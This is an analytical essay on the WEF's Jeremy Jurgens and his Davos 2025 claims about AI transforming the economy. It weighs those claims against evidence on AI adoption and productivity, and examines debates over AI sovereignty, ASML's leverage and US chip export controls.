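# Jeremy Jurgens on AI, the "Intelligent Age" and cooperation at Davos 2025

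## What Jurgens said at and after Davos 2025

Jeremy Jurgens was a managing director of the World Economic Forum, the Geneva-based organisation that holds a yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. Around the January 2025 meeting, he said that artificial intelligence (AI) is changing every part of the economy at once, that countries should back their strengths and cooperate instead of trying to build everything themselves, and that wide access to new technologies makes them easier to govern. These views appear in three short texts: a quotation in a press release, a podcast interview and an article.

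### The meeting and its two slogans

The Forum calls itself the International Organization for Public-Private Cooperation. Such cooperation means governments and companies, often with academics and civil society groups, working on shared problems, usually by voluntary agreement. CNA, in *World Economic Forum offers Lagarde its top job* (2026), described the Forum as a think tank and event organiser. The two descriptions are compatible, because the Forum can bring people together and publish what they agree on but cannot enforce it.

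The World Economic Forum held its 55th Annual Meeting, "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age", from 20 to 24 January 2025. In its closing press release, the World Economic Forum (2025) counted close to 3,000 participants and around 500 sessions and workshops. The programme had five themes: economic growth, jobs and skills, climate and nature, geopolitics ("Rebuilding Trust"), and the effect of new technology on business ("Industries in the Intelligent Age"). On the opening day, Donald Trump began his second term as US president. Robin Pomeroy, who hosts the podcast *Radio Davos* for the World Economic Forum (2025), told listeners that Trump had announced the country's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization and had vowed to use tariffs to bring jobs home. The agreement and the organization are two of the main arrangements for international collaboration,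 the subject of the meeting. Trump addressed the meeting from Washington three days after his inauguration.

Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder and then its chair, presented both of the meeting's slogans to the participants. In his opening remarks, reported in a press release of 21 January (World Economic Forum, 2025), he spoke of a "transition from the Industrial to the Intelligent Age". "Intelligent Age" is the Forum's name for the present period, in which AI and other fast-moving technologies change economies and societies. Schwab called the pace of change exponential and said it brought "unprecedented risks for humanity" but also a chance of "a new renaissance" in knowledge, health and culture.

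In response, Schwab called for "constructive optimism". He wanted people in government, business, civil society and academia to believe that they could improve the world together, and then to work out solutions to their shared problems. The Indian news agency PTI, in *Collaboration key to better future, no place for cynicism or negativity* (2025), reported the same speech as a call to restore trust and replace cynicism with practical steps. Few people at a conference would object to constructive optimism, and its practical meaning depends on what the person using the phrase wants done. In April, the World Economic Forum (2025) announced that Schwab, its founder, had stepped down as chair with immediate effect.

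### Jurgens's post

In 2025 Jurgens sat on the World Economic Forum's Managing Board and headed its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and its Centre for Cybersecurity, according to the Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is an older Forum label for the combined effect of AI, robotics, biotechnology and digital infrastructure. According to a biography on the Forum's website, he also oversaw all its industry initiatives, its communities of innovators and young technology companies, and its offices in China, India and Japan. Jurgens had worked at the Forum since 1999, and his roles there included chief information officer and chief representative in China. Before that, he had worked at Microsoft, the clothing company Patagonia and the Japanese Ministry of Finance.

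Jurgens once headed the Annual Meeting, according to his biography. When he calls the 2025 meeting a success and praises the Forum's technology centres, he is judging his own organisation's work, some of it from his own department.

Jurgens has very probably left the Forum since. The speakers' agency HiCue Speakers, in its profile *JEREMY JURGEN*, calls him a former managing director who held the post "until recently". The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026), published on 1 September 2026, still lists him on the Managing Board, but he is not among the ten managing directors on the Japanese edition of the Forum's leadership page, *私たちのリーダーシップとガバナンス* ("Our leadership and governance"). The leadership page appears to be newer, because it leaves out Thomas Buberl, the head of the insurer Axa, whom the Annual Report still includes. Swissinfo reported Buberl's exit from the Forum's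 board in August 2026 (*Axa CEO Thomas Buberl leaves WEF board*). Neither the agency nor the Forum gives a date or a reason for Jurgens's departure.

### The press release and the interview

The earliest of the three texts is a two-sentence statement by Jurgens in the World Economic Forum's closing press release of 24 January, under the heading "Industries in the Intelligent Age". He said that "leaders must balance innovation with responsibility" and that the discussions had dealt with getting the most out of emerging technologies, informing the governance frameworks meant to limit their harms, and using these technologies for prosperity and growth.

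The word "balance" suggests that innovation and responsibility can conflict. Jurgens does not say which should give way when they do, and two of the three purposes on that list are about gains. He does not mention AI by name. His statement is a general summary that commits him to very little, and others in the same part of the press release were less guarded. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that biology could make a century of progress in five or ten years if people get AI right. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, warned that AI would widen the digital divide "if we are not careful".

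Jurgens said more in his interview with Gayle Markovitz of the Forum, recorded during the week of the meeting. It closes the *Radio Davos* episode in which the heads of the Forum's centres look back on Davos. The Forum warns that the transcript, produced by speech-recognition software, may contain errors. In a colleague's part of the episode, for example, it has "deep AI" for what must have been "DPI", or digital public infrastructure. The transcript is reliable for the gist of Jurgens's answers but less so for his exact wording.

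In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Jurgens is asked about the meeting's achievements and first mentions that it took place at all. He says the Forum brought people together to "exchange, interact, disagree" and move towards concrete solutions at a time of economic and geopolitical tension, fast technological change and environmental crisis. He then names three areas of work, which are cutting industrial emissions, women's health, and AI. On AI, he reports strong interest and "a number of commitments" to promote it for prosperity, growth and inclusion, but does not say who made them or what each involved. He adds that a summit for Africa will follow in April.

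Jurgens chose "constructive optimism" as the phrase of the week and credited it to Schwab. He said people need a positive view of the future, "but it won't happen on its own", so they have to mobilise effort to achieve it.

Jurgens names Europe and applied technology as bright spots. He considers much of the criticism of Europe superficial and points to its strong skills, slowing inflation and debt that is low relative to much of the world. Sriram Gutta, a Forum colleague who works on economics, had said on the same podcast that the mood about Europe in Davos was "not so optimistic", and had mentioned the Draghi report, a 2024 diagnosis of Europe's weak productivity and innovation. Jurgens's list does not really answer that complaint, because a continent can have all these strengths and still fail to turn them into new companies.

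Jurgens is most concrete about technology. He says it can help factories use less energy, and that digital services can help farmers, especially smallholders, raise yields while using less water and fewer chemicals. These are uses of fairly ordinary tools, and they suggest much of what he has in mind when he talks about the benefits of AI. He mentions dangers only briefly, in a phrase about "recognising some of the risks and challenges", and doesn't discuss the governance of AI. He hopes leaders in 2025 will put stability first, stay positive, and be willing to "exchange and cooperate and then act".

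Cathy Li, then the Forum's head of AI, discussed AI sovereignty (a country's control over the AI it depends on) at some length in the same episode. Jurgens said nothing about it in the interview, although his article touches on it and a 2026 essay addresses it directly.

### The article

*How collaboration and technology are shaping the future economy* (Jurgens, 2025) is the fullest statement of his views. It first appeared in *The Economic Times*, an Indian business daily. The Forum republished it in April 2025, crediting the newspaper but not giving the original date. According to a note at the end, the views are the author's alone, not the Forum's. Some of the contents, such as a list of projects at the Forum's technology centre in India, reflect the Indian readership.

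Much of the article repeats the interview in better order. Jurgens calls constructive optimism the "defining element" of the meeting and says it puts problems "front and centre" and invites people to argue about solutions. He also senses that participants had moved on from the talk of "polycrises", or crises that feed one another, which he remembers from the 2023 meeting. Børge Brende, the Forum's president at the time, had a darker impression. He opened the same meeting by saying that the world was "between orders", with the old international order gone and no new one yet in shape.

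Jurgens offers two results as proof that cooperation works. Thirteen cities and regions, five of them in India, joined a Forum programme that now has 33 industrial clusters. Companies and public institutions in these clusters pledge to cut greenhouse gas emissions while adding growth and jobs. Jurgens also signed a letter of intent with Nigeria's health ministry that makes Nigeria the first "activator" in a network on maternal health. Both the pledges and the letter are voluntary commitments from which the parties can withdraw, and Jurgens means this kind of cooperation throughout.

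The passages on technology then build an argument, in roughly these steps:

1. Countries share many of their problems, and they can solve them and build on their economic strengths only if leaders put stability first and look for practical solutions.
2. AI and other frontier technologies (the Forum's broad term, which takes in quantum computing and robotics as well) now drive change in every sector, though sectors and countries are taking them up unevenly.
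3. These technologies should therefore offer opportunities to everyone. Jurgens calls this "democratizing technologies".
4. Technologies that more people can use are easier to govern, and better governance makes misuse rarer and less acceptable.
5. Opportunities for everyone also require collaboration. Businesses and countries should work out where their competitive advantages lie and put their money there.
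6. They can encourage open markets and supply chains as well, which makes them less dependent on proprietary systems, meaning technology that one owner controls.
7. Governments and companies must still protect critical infrastructure and build capacity where they are "strategically weak".

After the call for opportunities for everyone, the argument splits into two parts. The first is that wide access makes governance easier, which reduces misuse. The second is that specialisation, combined with open markets, reduces dependence. A reader could accept that countries should specialise and still doubt that wide access helps governance, or the other way round.

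Jurgens offers evidence for the opening step, but it does not address the point in dispute. He cites growth forecasts for 2025 and 2026 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as a sign that many economies have sound fundamentals. Even if they do, it does not follow that they can build on those fundamentals *only* by putting stability first, and some reforms that would help an economy are disruptive. The clusters and the Nigerian letter are more relevant because they show governments and companies agreeing on something without a treaty. But both were at an early stage, and Jurgens gives no figure for emissions cut or mothers' lives saved.

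Jurgens bases his claim that the Intelligent Age is "transforming everything simultaneously" on his own impression and gives no data for it. He then uses Indian projects on AI, climate technology, air transport and space as examples of what he would like to see. He describes them by their aims (one "seeks to unlock" AI's potential, another "is exploring" how aircraft could relieve congested cities), and he concedes that moving from pilot projects to wide use "remains a huge challenge".

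Jurgens does give a reason for specialisation, which he presents as a theme that emerged from the meeting: a country wastes money if it tries to "replicate the unachievable". But he doesn't say how to tell what is unachievable, and a few lines later he tells governments to build capacity where they are strategically weak. These two pieces of advice can conflict. A country with excellent hospitals and no chip industry would spend on medical AI and buy its chips abroad if it backed its strengths, but it might spend the same money on chips if it tried to repair its strategic weaknesses. It could follow both by buying most things and keeping some capacity of its own wherever losing foreign supply would do real damage. Jurgens does not say where that is, which is most of what a finance minister would want to know.

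The argument that open markets reduce dependence is incomplete. Even in a fully open market, a country can end up with one foreign supplier whose system it can neither inspect nor replace. To avoid this, it needs several suppliers and the ability to switch between them. The argument also assumes that markets will stay open, but Jurgens mentions neither Trump nor tariffs in the article or the interview.

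The branch on governance is the least developed. Jurgens writes that democratizing technologies "will, in turn, make them easier to govern", but he doesn't explain how. More users could mean more people who understand a technology and notice when it goes wrong, but it could equally mean more people to supervise. The remaining step, from better governance to less misuse, is close to true by definition, because preventing misuse is a large part of what people mean by governing a technology well, so the whole branch depends on the quoted claim.

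## Is AI transforming the whole economy at once?

Jurgens argues in the article that technologies like AI are "the paramount driver of change and disruption throughout sectors", and that this change is faster than earlier ones and reaches everything at once. He also says that adoption is uneven and that pilot projects are hard to scale up.

The last two parts conflict with the second. If banks adopt AI this year and hospitals ten years later, and many pilot projects never expand, the economy is not changing all at once. The claim is defensible if "everything" refers to AI's reach, because AI has some use in almost every line of work. It is much harder to defend if it means that most sectors already produce things differently because of AI. Jurgens writes in the present tense, which suggests he means the latter.

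His examples from the interview, energy-saving factories and digital services for small farms, fit the first meaning better. The factories, at least, continue a longer trend. Kiva Allgood, who leads the World Economic Forum's work on manufacturing, said on the same Forum podcast that her industry had used machine learning (software that finds patterns in data) and automation "for decades".

The farming example has a real case behind it. Jurgens's World Economic Forum author page lists an article about chilli growers in India's Khammam district who doubled their incomes with a chatbot adviser, AI-based quality checks and a digital marketplace. The marketplace could have raised their prices without AI, so AI may account for only part of the gain. The project also covered only one district, and expanding it to the rest of India is the difficulty Jurgens describes.

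### Why technologies might advance together

Jurgens has a theory of why so much should change together. It first appears in "Rhythms of innovation", a January 2025 article that the World Economic Forum lists under Jurgens and Kary Bheemaiah, of the consultancy Capgemini. They propose that technologies advance by combining, in a repeating cycle where different technologies merge into hybrids, systems join up, and progress speeds up.

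The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Report* (2025), produced with Capgemini, develops this at length. Jurgens signed its foreword with Cathy Li and Capgemini's chief executive, Aiman Ezzat. They borrow W. Brian Arthur's point, from his book *The Nature of Technology*, that inventions combine existing technologies and then become building blocks for further ones. An advance in one field should therefore spill over into others. When the World Economic Forum (2025) announced the report, Jurgens spoke of "rapid advances across multiple technology domains", so his claim is that several technologies are advancing together, with AI as the most important.

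The report divides the process into three stages:

- **Combination:** Firms join technologies that complement each other, often a new one with a mature one.
- **Convergence:** The combination lets firms enter new value chains, meaning the series of steps and companies through which a product gets made and sold.
- **Compounding:** As more people adopt the result, costs fall, common standards appear and other firms build on it, which sets off new combinations.

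Cloud computing and machine learning went through all three stages. The combination came when cloud computing, which lets firms rent computing power over the internet, made machine learning affordable for those that could not buy the powerful machines it needs. Convergence followed as companies in many industries used the two together to analyze data and recommend products to customers. Finally, wide adoption turned these tools into standard services and lowered their cost.

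The World Economic Forum dates this cycle from the mid-2010s to 2021 and thinks a second one is under way. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other firms adapt, are becoming commodities. Companies that want to stand out are combining them with specialised data and hardware.

The mechanism is plausible and supports the claim about reach, but the dates give Jurgens less support. This cycle took more than five years even in software, where change is comparatively easy. In the report's example of electric vehicles, battery costs took 15 years to fall by 90%, and early buyers faced high prices, short ranges and too few chargers. If compounding takes this long, industries that start at different times will be at very different points in any given year.

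Combining technologies isn't new either. In *8 technologies, '3Cs' and one new innovation paradigm*, Bheemaiah and Kuang (2025) write that the steam engine and the internet also grew out of earlier technologies, and that a similar pattern is now unfolding "faster and at a greater scale". Their theory explains how change spreads, but it also applies to earlier transformations. The case that this one is different therefore depends on its speed and scale, and Bheemaiah and Kuang offer no measurements of earlier periods for comparison.

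The report's evidence is also selective. The World Economic Forum and Capgemini split eight fields of technology into 238 components, which could form 28,203 pairs, and ended up with 23 patterns of combination. They kept only combinations that already had uses across industries. The patterns are evidence that such combinations exist, but not of how common they are or how much of the economy they have changed. Some of the gains are modest, too. A system from the US hospital group UPMC that combines machine learning with genome sequencing and patient records to control infections saves hospitals up to $700,000 over two years.

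The Forum has since put more weight on the obstacles. In the World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence* (2026), an April follow-up, the three stages run in parallel instead of in sequence, and progress stalls when a new combination meets resistance in the value chain. The Forum's press release, *Technology Convergence Is Redefining Competitive Advantage* (2026), identifies the difficulty of connecting AI and digital tools with real-world operations as the main barrier to wider use. This supports the fourth part of Jurgens's claim and brings the Forum close to the view of those who doubt the second part.

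### The case that organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put the rival view well in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* because they don't play down the technology. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on those capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the term isn't dismissive. They argue that in safety-critical fields, use lags decades behind invention.

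Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI cut discovery to a single day, making it more than a thousand times faster, patients would still wait eight years, a third less than before.

In the World Economic Forum's closing press release, Amodei guessed that biology could make a century of progress in five or ten years. Kapoor and colleagues criticise predictions of a compressed century, and link to an essay by Amodei when they do so. But his Davos remark was about progress in biology, which could be that fast even if Kapoor and colleagues are right that patients will benefit more slowly. Researchers could learn a century's worth of biology in a decade while most of the resulting treatments were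 still in trials.

The main disagreement is over whether AI can also speed up the slow steps. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulation could replace some testing and how regulators might change, and they criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake. But they reject the assumption that a sufficiently capable AI will remove such obstacles by itself. Some of the delay in a drug trial is paperwork and planning, which AI could plausibly shorten a lot. But if doctors need to know whether a drug is safe after five years of use, someone has to take it for five years, unless a simulation becomes good enough to trust instead.

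A decent reply in Jurgens's defence is that old organisations don't have to change if new ones can replace them. Allgood said on the World Economic Forum podcast that the video rental chain Blockbuster went out of business because it failed to adapt to the internet. Li expected the greatest benefits to go to "AI-first" organisations. Such replacement can be quick in retail or software, but it's much slower for hospitals, schools and ministries, which make up a large part of any modern economy and rarely close because a competitor has better technology.

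### The economic evidence by late 2026

The best broad evidence on adoption comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), staff at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. They think AI has the three marks of a general-purpose technology: it spreads widely, leads to further innovations, and keeps improving. This supports Jurgens's view of AI's reach. They also find that adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but most firms use AI only lightly or not at all. That fits his point about uneven adoption and counts heavily against the idea that AI is "transforming everything simultaneously".

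The effects on output are smaller still. Carollo and colleagues find only a small effect on total US productivity so far, and small and mixed effects on jobs. US productivity growth had recently picked up, but they attribute this mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. If so, AI was not yet the "paramount driver" of change in how much American workers produce. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, and adoption is rising so fast that the effects could change within a year or two. Firms may also need time to reorganise their work before AI affects their output, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect.

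Slow organisations are probably only part of the explanation. AI systems have made rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. A lot of ordinary work is also open-ended, since nobody can check a marketing plan or a staffing decision the way they can check a proof. So a model can improve enormously on tests and still be of limited help, even to an office that is eager to use it.

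AI has had a clearer effect on spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate how much the boom in building data centres, which house the computers that run AI, had affected the economy. Construction had raised gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's total output, by an estimated 0.3%. The figure is low because most of the investment goes on imports, which do not count towards US output. The construction boom and the rise in share prices that came with it had together added an estimated 0.6% to GDP and cut unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

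These numbers exclude any productivity gains, so they don't measure AI's total contribution to the economy. Furman believes such gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He also stresses that his model is one of several possible ones. His estimate somewhat weakens the first part of Jurgens's claim, since even a huge building programme had moved total output by less than 1%. It also shows one way AI reaches across the economy, though not one Jurgens was celebrating. The extra demand pushes up interest rates, which holds back housing and so affects people who never use AI.

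Both studies cover only the United States, so they can't test what Jurgens says about differences between countries. They also don't track pilot projects, so light use by most firms could mean that pilots are failing to grow or that many firms never started one.

Li's forecast in the World Economic Forum podcast is far larger than anything in these studies. Li, not Jurgens, said that AI would add between $7.6 trillion and $17.9 trillion in value to the global economy by 2032. Li based this on expected revenue growth, starting with 50% between 2023 and 2026 for the companies leading in AI adoption, but did not name the study behind it. Much of that growth had yet to happen when Li spoke in January 2025.

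Revenue is also a poor guide to value for the whole economy. When a company wins customers from a rival, its revenue rises and the rival's falls, and the economy may gain very little. The companies that lead in adopting AI are unlikely to be typical, and some may have adopted it early because they were already growing. The top of Li's range is more than twice the bottom, and readers can't tell which assumptions account for the gap without the study.

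### A measure for "never in human history"

Jurgens follows his claim about simultaneous change with a stronger one: "Never in human history have we witnessed this level of change." Whether that is true depends on what he is measuring, which he doesn't say.

Investment is the measure that best supports Jurgens's view. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that building data centres and their power supply in the United States will cost an average of 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, or about $10.3 trillion in total. Relative to the economy, this would exceed the country's investment booms in canals, railways, electrification, highways and telecommunications. But the projection covers only one country and measures spending, and even record spending on data centres could change the economy less than the railways did.

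A better measure would look at results and cover both speed and breadth. Researchers could measure speed by the growth of output per hour over a decade, and breadth by the number of sectors in which that growth rose well above its earlier trend in the same decade. They could then compare the AI decade with the decades in which factories and homes adopted electricity. Jurgens also speaks of disruption, so they might add the share of workers who had to change occupation, because a technology can disrupt people's jobs without raising output much.

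No such statistics exist for most of human history, so researchers could at most show that the change is the largest since good records began. The evidence does not yet support even that claim, since Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had a small effect on productivity in the United States. It could support the claim later if productivity rose sharply in most sectors within the same few years.

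## Should countries specialise or build their own AI?

In his 2025 article, Jurgens advised countries to fund their competitive advantages and hoped that open markets would make countries less reliant on proprietary systems. He did not say what a country should do if a foreign supplier cuts off access.

On the World Economic Forum's podcast during Davos week in 2025, Cathy Li asked whether AI sovereignty was feasible and, if so, whether it was desirable. She thought the upfront investment was too large for many countries or regions to own the entire value chain, so regional collaboration was the most feasible route to sovereignty. That week the Forum launched an initiative based on this idea, AI Competitiveness through Regional Collaboration. It grew out of the AI Governance Alliance, a Forum network of more than 460 organisations, and its priority regions were Africa, the Middle East and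 South-East Asia. In *AI sovereignty requires partnerships, not isolation, says World Economic Forum’s AI chief*, Davies reports that Li spoke at Davos a year later of moving from "full national AI ownership" towards "strategic interdependence".

In *The myth of AI sovereignty*, Jurgens makes a fuller case for specialising than Li does. The essay first appeared in *Foreign Policy*, and the World Economic Forum republished it in April 2026. Jurgens thinks the whole pursuit of AI sovereignty is a mistake, whereas Li kept the word "sovereignty" but gave it a modest meaning.

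### The argument for being indispensable

Jurgens starts with the supply chain for AI chips, which depends on a few firms that nobody can replace quickly. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and cost about $380 million each. ASML needs two German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea dominate chip manufacturing, Nvidia dominates the graphics processors that run AI, and SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the fast memory those processors use.

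These firms also improve together. A better ASML machine makes new chip designs possible, the new designs need faster memory, and Samsung develops it. By the time a country has copied one firm, that firm and the others will have improved. Jurgens concludes that countries should give up on owning the chain and become essential to it. He calls the goal "strategic autonomy", meaning enough leverage and choice to act independently without owning everything.

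His opening example is TSMC's complex in Arizona, where he says the United States is spending "nearly $12 billion" to replicate Taiwanese production. In 2024 the US Commerce Department awarded TSMC a similar amount, up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans. But TSMC is paying for most of the project, and in March 2025 it raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion. So the United States is subsidising TSMC to move some of its own production, which ought to be easier than copying TSMC without its help. Jurgens still expects the Arizona plants to be a generation behind Taiwan's. If he is right, a country starting without TSMC's help would do worse.

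With this lag, the plants won't make the United States the world leader in chipmaking, but they could still serve as a backup. If a blockade cut off Taiwan, chips one generation old would be very valuable.

His other main example is China, which he says has spent $150 billion "in part" to replicate Dutch lithography. Jurgens doesn't say how much of that went to lithography, so the figure doesn't show what the failed attempt cost. He makes a stronger point when he says that Chinese firms are still several generations behind in advanced lithography after 20 years of state plans for technological independence.

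But his argument is strongest for lithography and weakest for AI models. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* recounts that in April 2026 Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, briefly led a ranking of open-weight models (those anyone can download and run). The Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip finds that open models have consistently closed the gap to the most advanced models within months. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, against 59 for the United States and 35 for China, according to ministry figures in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). It is also a leading maker of memory chips, so it specialises in one part of the AI supply chain while also building its own models.

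Jurgens seems to accept this in practice. He praises Falcon and SEA-LION, language models that the United Arab Emirates and Singapore built for their own languages and cultures, which is what many governments mean by sovereign AI. He also praises Rapidus, a Japanese government-backed venture to make advanced chips. He presents it as a niche because it will put fast, customised production ahead of volume. But Japan is trying to build factories in a field where TSMC is far ahead, which makes it hard to distinguish this kind of specialisation from replication.

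### Why governments want their own

Jurgens appeals to Adam Smith and to comparative advantage, the idea that countries grow wealthier by making what they are relatively best at and trading for the rest. But Smith ranked defence above wealth, so he supported England's Navigation Acts, which reserved much of the country's trade for its own ships. Advocates of sovereignty make a similar exception for AI.

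The main worry about relying on foreign AI is that somebody else can switch it off. According to Brookings, the US government directed Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that it restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

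The outage was short, and users could turn to other companies' models. But the strongest of those were American too, and no foreign government had a say in when the outage ended. George Williamson, the head of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, has since argued that the UK needs its own AI for this reason, according to *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026).

Governments also worry that foreign courts and agencies could demand data from the companies that hold it, or compel those companies to cooperate, according to *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Keeping the servers at home doesn't solve this if their owner still answers to another government. A European cloud law therefore defines sovereignty by EU ownership and control, but nobody has yet tested that definition, according to *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching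 first in Canada* (Stan, 2026).

The Center for Data Innovation (2025) calls this kind of policy protectionism. It objects that Britain would favour an AI service located in the UK and aligned with national goals over a foreign one that was equally secure and capable. The objection has some merit, because the British strategy lists competitive advantage among its aims, alongside resilience. But much of the dispute is about whether a foreign service can be equally secure. A service that a foreign government can suspend is less secure than one it can't, however well both protect their data. The British rule is also poorly designed to address that danger, because locating a data centre in the UK offers no protection if its owner must obey an order from the US government to suspend the service.

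The last worry is about relying on regulation. The EU has used rules to influence American technology companies, and Brookings acknowledges that access to the European market has changed how they behave. But it calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management", because a regulator can credibly threaten to ban a supplier only if the country could manage without it. If hospitals and power grids run on one company's system, the company won't believe the threat.

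### Owning the chain or being able to switch

Few of these critics want countries to own the whole AI supply chain. Brookings advises middle powers such as Japan and the European countries against pursuing complete self-sufficiency, and the sums involved explain why. Five American companies were expected to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, while the EU hopes for €30 billion in public and private money for its programme of large AI computing centres. Tanner and colleagues treat sovereignty as a spectrum and call ownership of the full chain "structurally infeasible for almost any country". Their report's publishers, Brookings and the Brussels institute CEPS, both take money from large American technology companies, though they deny that donations influence their findings. But critics who worry much more about dependence reach the same conclusion.

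So most serious advocates of sovereignty don't believe Jurgens's "myth" either. He would reply that governments do, since he says they are on course to spend more than $1 trillion on a sovereign stack by 2030. He doesn't say where the number comes from, and much of what governments call sovereign spending goes on buying imported equipment, not on trying to replace it. Deloitte predicted that countries would commit over $100 billion to sovereign AI computing in 2026, and cited Nvidia's forecast of $20 billion in chip sales to sovereign data centres in 2025.

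People still disagree about how a country should protect itself once it admits that it will depend on others. It can make others need it, so that they hesitate to cut it off, or it can avoid depending on any one of them. The essay is almost entirely about the first method.

Suppose Dutch hospitals relied on an AI system that the Netherlands could lose access to. The country could threaten to hold back ASML's machines, which would make a cut-off less likely. But if one happened anyway, the hospitals would be without the system until the threat worked. A country with no such leverage could keep its hospitals running through a cut-off if it had a second supplier and records in a format that both systems can read.

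Tanner and colleagues recommend that countries make switching possible by mapping their dependence layer by layer, spreading purchases over several suppliers, and writing common standards into public contracts so that customers can move their work. A piece in The Korea Times (2026) argues that governments must also be able to evaluate AI systems themselves, because a buyer who can't judge the alternatives has little choice. A commentary in Fortune (2026) goes further and asks that customers be able to run the same system on different clouds or on their own machines, and keep it running if outside services shut down. The commentary comes from Cohere, a Canadian company that would profit from this, but the standard is sensible because a government can test it quickly by disconnecting the supplier.

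Jurgens's earlier article, with its call for open markets, came closer to recommending the ability to switch than the essay does.

### What ASML does for the Netherlands

Jurgens claims that ASML gives the Dutch "effective veto power over one irreplaceable node". He exaggerates a little when he says that the Dutch neither design nor make chips, since NXP, a large producer of chips for cars, is Dutch. But nothing else in the country is as important for AI, and ASML's niche should confer power if any niche can.

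Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, argues that the United States has more control over ASML than the Netherlands does. An ASML division in San Diego builds the light source for every EUV machine. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the US government can restrict goods made abroad if they rely on American technology, and the Netherlands has no equivalent. The Dutch have restricted ASML's exports, but under American pressure. They withdrew the company's licence to ship its most advanced machines to China in 2019, after their prime minister visited the White House, and added more limits in 2023, when China accounted for about a third of ASML's revenue.

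In 2026 Congress was considering a further step, the MATCH Act, which would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to bring their export controls into line with American ones. If they failed to, Washington would have to extend its rule to any machine containing a single American component, including nearly everything ASML builds. The Dutch government sent a trade delegation to lobby against the bill.

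Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk, of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, see more Dutch leverage here because, as Casteels reports their argument, Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced machines out of China. Casteels finds the reasoning sound but answers that the Netherlands needs American parts and markets far more than the United States needs Dutch consent. The bill is evidence for both sides. Washington would have little reason to offer the Dutch 150 days if it could command ASML without difficulty, but it probably wouldn't set a deadline if it feared a Dutch veto.

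Jurgens's own account of the supply chain also weakens the claim. If every irreplaceable part gives its home government a veto, then Germany has one through Zeiss and Trumpf, and the United States has one through the light source. The Dutch could then block sales of the machines, but they would need German and American agreement to promise a machine to anyone.

Blocking sales would also be expensive. ASML earned less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of more than €32 billion in the European region, so a broad export ban would destroy its business. Chipmakers would keep using the machines they already own, at least until those needed servicing. Even ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has argued that Europe lacks leverage at the chip layer, according to RCR Wireless' *ASML's warning for Europe*. ASML gets the Dutch a hearing in Washington that most countries of their size would not get,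 but it doesn't protect them from an ally that controls part of the product.

### What dependence and replication cost in 2026

China is the best test of both costs, because its companies depend on American chips while its government is paying to replace them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, and 12 million is equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access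 to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries.

Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). No such complete cut-off had happened. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could fall behind by up to nine months. The chip rule would not be the only cause, because American companies were also cracking down on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

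If these estimates are right, dependence on foreign computing has seriously harmed Moonshot but has not destroyed it. The dependence had also brought large benefits, since with access to that computing the start-up had produced what was, for a while, the leading open-weight model.

Replication also looks expensive, and it has not freed companies like Moonshot from foreign suppliers. If there were enough good Chinese chips, Moonshot could replace the lost overseas computing at home and would have little reason to expect a longer wait between releases. Its forecast therefore fits Jurgens's claim that money alone isn't enough to reach the frontier.

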